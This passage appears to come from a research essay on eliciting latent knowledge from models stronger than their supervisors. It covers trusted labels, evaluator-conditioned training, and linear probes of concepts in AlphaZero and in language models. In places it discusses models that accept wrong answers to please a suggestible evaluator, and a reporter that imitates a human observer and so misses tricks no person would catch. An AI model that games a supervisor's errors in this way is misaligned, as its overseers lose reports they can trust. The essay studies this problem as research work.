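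A more direct approach is to get trusted labels for inputs on which the two candidate directions disagree. If t and a are the only candidates and the labels contain no errors, one such label is enough to choose between them. An experimenter who didn't know where the candidates disagree would need 29 random trusted labels for a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement in the 90% example, and 299 if the supervisor were right 99% of the time.

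Mixing trusted labels into the training data is much less effective. If a random share q of the labels is correct and the rest equal a, least squares learns q·t + (1 − q)·a, which matches the truth t where t and a disagree only when q is above one half. The trusted labels need extra weight, or need to be used separately to choose between directions.

The deeper objection is that t and a may not be the only candidates. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted operator who tampers with the camera in ways that fool other people, then labels the scenes correctly. These labels rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would match all the trusted labels and fail only on tricks no person would think of.

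Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined consistency checks with true labels from an easier task, and the other combined many probes. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Mallen and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector can flag that the model may be answering unusually, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

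In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model about the supervisor's weakness instead of trying to hide it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.5, and the reward for accepting a wrong answer rose with that number. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, a value absent from training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. But results were split across the nine training runs, three of which failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

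The test was also easier than the problem that motivates it. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1 and accepting it earned s, so training favoured the truth whenever s was below 1. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the correct sums. Supervisors who don't know which of their answers are wrong can't describe their errors this precisely, or provide examples that reward the truth more than agreement with them.

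## Are concepts the supervisor does not understand linearly decodable in strong models?

A supervisor may understand a concept but not know whether it applies in a particular case, or may lack the concept altogether. For example, a mathematician knows what it means for a conjecture to be true but may be unable to tell whether a particular conjecture is. A child who has never heard of prime numbers can't tell whether even a small number is prime.

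### Hard cases and missing concepts

In the mathematician's case, linear decodability would mean that one direction separates true from false statements on both easy and hard questions. Labels on easy questions might then be enough to find that direction, depending on what the supervisor does with the hard ones.

Let t be the true answer (±1), and let k be +1 for easy questions and −1 for hard ones. Easy and hard questions are equally common, and k is independent of t. The supervisor is always right on easy questions. The table shows what a linear student learns from unlimited weak labels.

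| Supervisor on hard questions | Student's features | Student learns | Student on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 1, t, k | ½t | Always right |
| Always says "no" | 1, t, k | ½t + ½k − ½ | Always "no", but true statements score higher |
| Guesses at random | 1, t, k, t·k | ½t + ½t·k | Outputs 0 |

The truth is perfectly decodable in every row. In the last row, the student can represent truth on easy questions separately from truth on hard ones, so it learns to predict the truth on easy questions but learns nothing about the hard ones. Real models may be closer to the first row, since in the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues trained, their best probes trained on easy questions still worked fairly well on hard ones.

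Linear decodability is harder to define when the supervisor lacks the concept altogether. Every direction in a representation defines some linearly decodable function, so the claim that unknown concepts are decodable is trivially true without an independent standard for what counts as a concept. One such standard is that knowing the concept should help someone do a task. But testing a particular concept with an ordinary probe requires labels, and only someone who already has the concept can supply them.

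Label-free methods can miss a quantity even when it is linearly decodable. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models* (2026) examined small recurrent networks for this scale, which is roughly how much a forecast is likely to be revised. A linear probe on 32 internal gates could decode it, but two simple label-free methods, one based on the average gate value and one on a ratio of successive values, could not. Training the probe required known values of the scale, which nobody would have in practice.

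### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

Board games avoid part of this difficulty because a program can become stronger than any person without learning from people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible future moves.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network represented human chess concepts. They took most of their concepts from components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and from 116 functions of their own, such as one that checks whether a pawn is pinned to the king. For each concept, they trained sparse linear probes, which use only a small share of the activations, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They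 did this at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

Many concepts became much easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network usually did far worse, and probes could not predict random labels. McGrath and colleagues' 2021 preprint reports an R² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score of a position from the middle layers onwards. Linear probes therefore left less than a quarter of the score's variance unexplained.

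This shows that a network can represent human concepts linearly without having seen human data. But people already had these concepts, and AlphaZero beat the previous generation of engines, so Stockfish's score is closer to a weaker supervisor's judgment than to the truth about a position. Among the largest probe errors, in all 12 cases where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's search handles exchanges separately, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network probably does.

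### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They replaced human labels with AlphaZero's own preferences between plans:

1. They selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve something the network had learned late.
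2. From AlphaZero's search, they took the line of play it preferred and several inferior alternatives.
3. They found a sparse vector v whose product with the activations, v·h, was higher along the preferred line than along the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Each such vector was a candidate concept.
4. They collected other positions in which the same vector distinguished the preferred line from an inferior one. These became the concept's examples.

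The researchers then applied two filters to the candidates. The teachability filter kept a concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained this version on some examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept a concept's vector only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 1.7% of the original candidates if the percentages apply in sequence.

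Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

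The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the concepts count as independent observations, eight rises, two falls and a total improvement of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.3 the improvement would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would have helped. The researchers made this comparison with the AI students, and those trained on concept examples learned more. But they also did better on ordinary positions, so the examples seem to have taught some general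 chess skill too.

The study by Schut and colleagues supports the claim that at least some useful, unfamiliar patterns of play correspond to directions in AlphaZero's network. It can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is linear. The method assumed that concepts are sparse directions, so it could not have returned a nonlinear one. The rejected candidates were also directions, so they aren't evidence of nonlinearity either.

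The grandmasters may not have lacked these concepts altogether. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move creates a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. The researchers suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. The grandmasters may therefore have been more like the mathematician with a hard conjecture than the child who has never heard of primes.

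A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects this work to eliciting latent knowledge and mentions Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems. But chess is a favourable case, because AlphaZero's search supplies pairs of better and worse plans and the rules determine who wins. A question such as whether a complicated program is safe to run has no comparable source of pairs.

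### Why an unfamiliar concept might be linear

Each layer of a neural network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. If many later computations use the same fact, storing it along one direction in the activations lets each of them recover it with a single weighted sum. A concept that is useful for many predictions should therefore tend to become linearly decodable somewhere in the network, whether or not people have a word for it. Burns and colleagues mention John Wentworth's related hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit.

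Results from AlphaZero give this some support. When McGrath and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, its concept plots looked similar, but its preferences in some openings changed. In one well-known position, two training runs gave about 90% probability to one of Black's replies, while two others gave over 85% to another reply that experts consider equally good. Different runs may converge on the concepts that good play requires and still prefer different moves when several are equally good.

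The argument applies to concepts the network uses, which may not be the ones a supervisor wants to teach. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to decode and then harder. That measure depends on both which threats exist and how much Stockfish values each one. More specific facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, were easy to decode. AlphaZero may have recognized the threats but valued them differently than Stockfish does.

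*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar decline with depth in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. AlphaZero's later layers also lost linear information about threats and the balance of pieces. A network might discard these concepts after using them or re-encode them nonlinearly. In either case, a linear readout of a frozen student's last layer has trouble recovering them.

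Low scores don't always mean that the categories differ. McGrath and colleagues point out that a sparse probe may miss a concept encoded across many squares of the board, which might explain why several pawn concepts were hard to decode.

Knowledge can also be spread over many steps of computation. AlphaZero is superhuman when its network is combined with search, which ran 800 simulations per move during training. The network alone represents some consequences one move ahead, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate. But the reason a move is best may emerge only after the search has examined many positions, so no single activation vector has to contain it. Similarly, a language model that can settle a conjecture after hours of written reasoning may have no direction for "this conjecture is true" when it first reads the statement.

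### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In most weak-to-strong experiments, people understand the relevant concepts even if the small supervisor does not. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make the results too optimistic, because their student models' pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the SciQ science test, with correct answers written by people. They call this problem pretraining leakage. A superhuman model might instead acquire its most advanced knowledge through reinforcement learning or self-supervised learning, without any human statement of that knowledge in its training data. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit, and conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

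The image experiment partly answers the objection, because the DINO students had learned from pictures without category labels. AlphaZero provides stronger evidence, since its network learned without human games and still represented many human concepts linearly. Neither result fully answers it, because people had already defined the image categories and chess concepts, and researchers chose ones they could label. Concepts that are easy for people to define might also be unusually easy for a network to represent.

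### Answers that arrive later

A better test would use questions that nobody could answer when the labels were made but that have since been answered. There seems to be very little probing work of this kind. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) probes the internal representations of forecasting language models, focusing on calibration and faithfulness. Whether forecasts are calibrated is related to, but different from, whether a direction fitted to known outcomes also identifies unknown ones.

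*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers have extracted biological concepts from models of microscope images and of epigenetic data. It adds that most scientific models are still judged on how well they predict for particular tasks, rather than on whether they yield new concepts. Sparse autoencoders describe activations as combinations of a few directions, so they look for linear concepts by design, as the AlphaZero method does. If laboratory results confirmed such a concept, they would show that it was useful, but not how many others the method had missed.

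Formal mathematics could now supply suitable labels. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave language models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The models settled 147 of them at a budget of $50 per attempt. A probing study could use such conjectures as follows:

1. Train a probe on easy statements that the supervisor can check.
2. Before anyone settles the conjectures, record the student's activations on them and fix the probe's predictions.
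3. Once proofs or disproofs arrive, score those predictions. Compare them with the guesses of mathematicians, the model's own immediate answers and a classifier that sees only the wording.
4. Train a second probe on some of the new answers and test it on the rest.

The second probe would help separate two explanations for a failure by the first:

| Probe trained on easy statements | Probe trained on later answers | Likely explanation |
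|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Truth is linear, and easy labels find the direction |
| Fails | Succeeds | Truth is linear, but easy labels find a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | Truth is nonlinear or not yet computed, or there are too few labels |

With 147 conjectures, half of them true, an accuracy above about 58% would be distinguishable from guessing. That sample is large enough to test a fixed probe but too small to fit thousands of weights reliably, so the second probe would have to use only a few prominent directions. The conjectures that models settle are also probably easier than the rest, and Adamczewski notes that most had likely received little attention.

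Forecasts would provide more varied questions, but the events must happen after the model's training data end. Some studies have used earlier events and told the model to ignore any information about the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared this with cases where the outcome was missing from the training data, and concluded that it is not an adequate substitute. The problem could be worse for a probe, because an instruction to ignore an answer doesn't remove it from the activations.

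These tests cover hard applications of concepts that people already have. To test a concept the supervisor lacks, researchers could train a model only on data from before a scientific discovery, then ask experts who know about the discovery to label examples for a linear probe. Probes on the raw inputs and on an untrained network would show how much training had contributed. If the concept was decodable, they could then train a student on labels that follow only the older theory and check whether it used the new concept.
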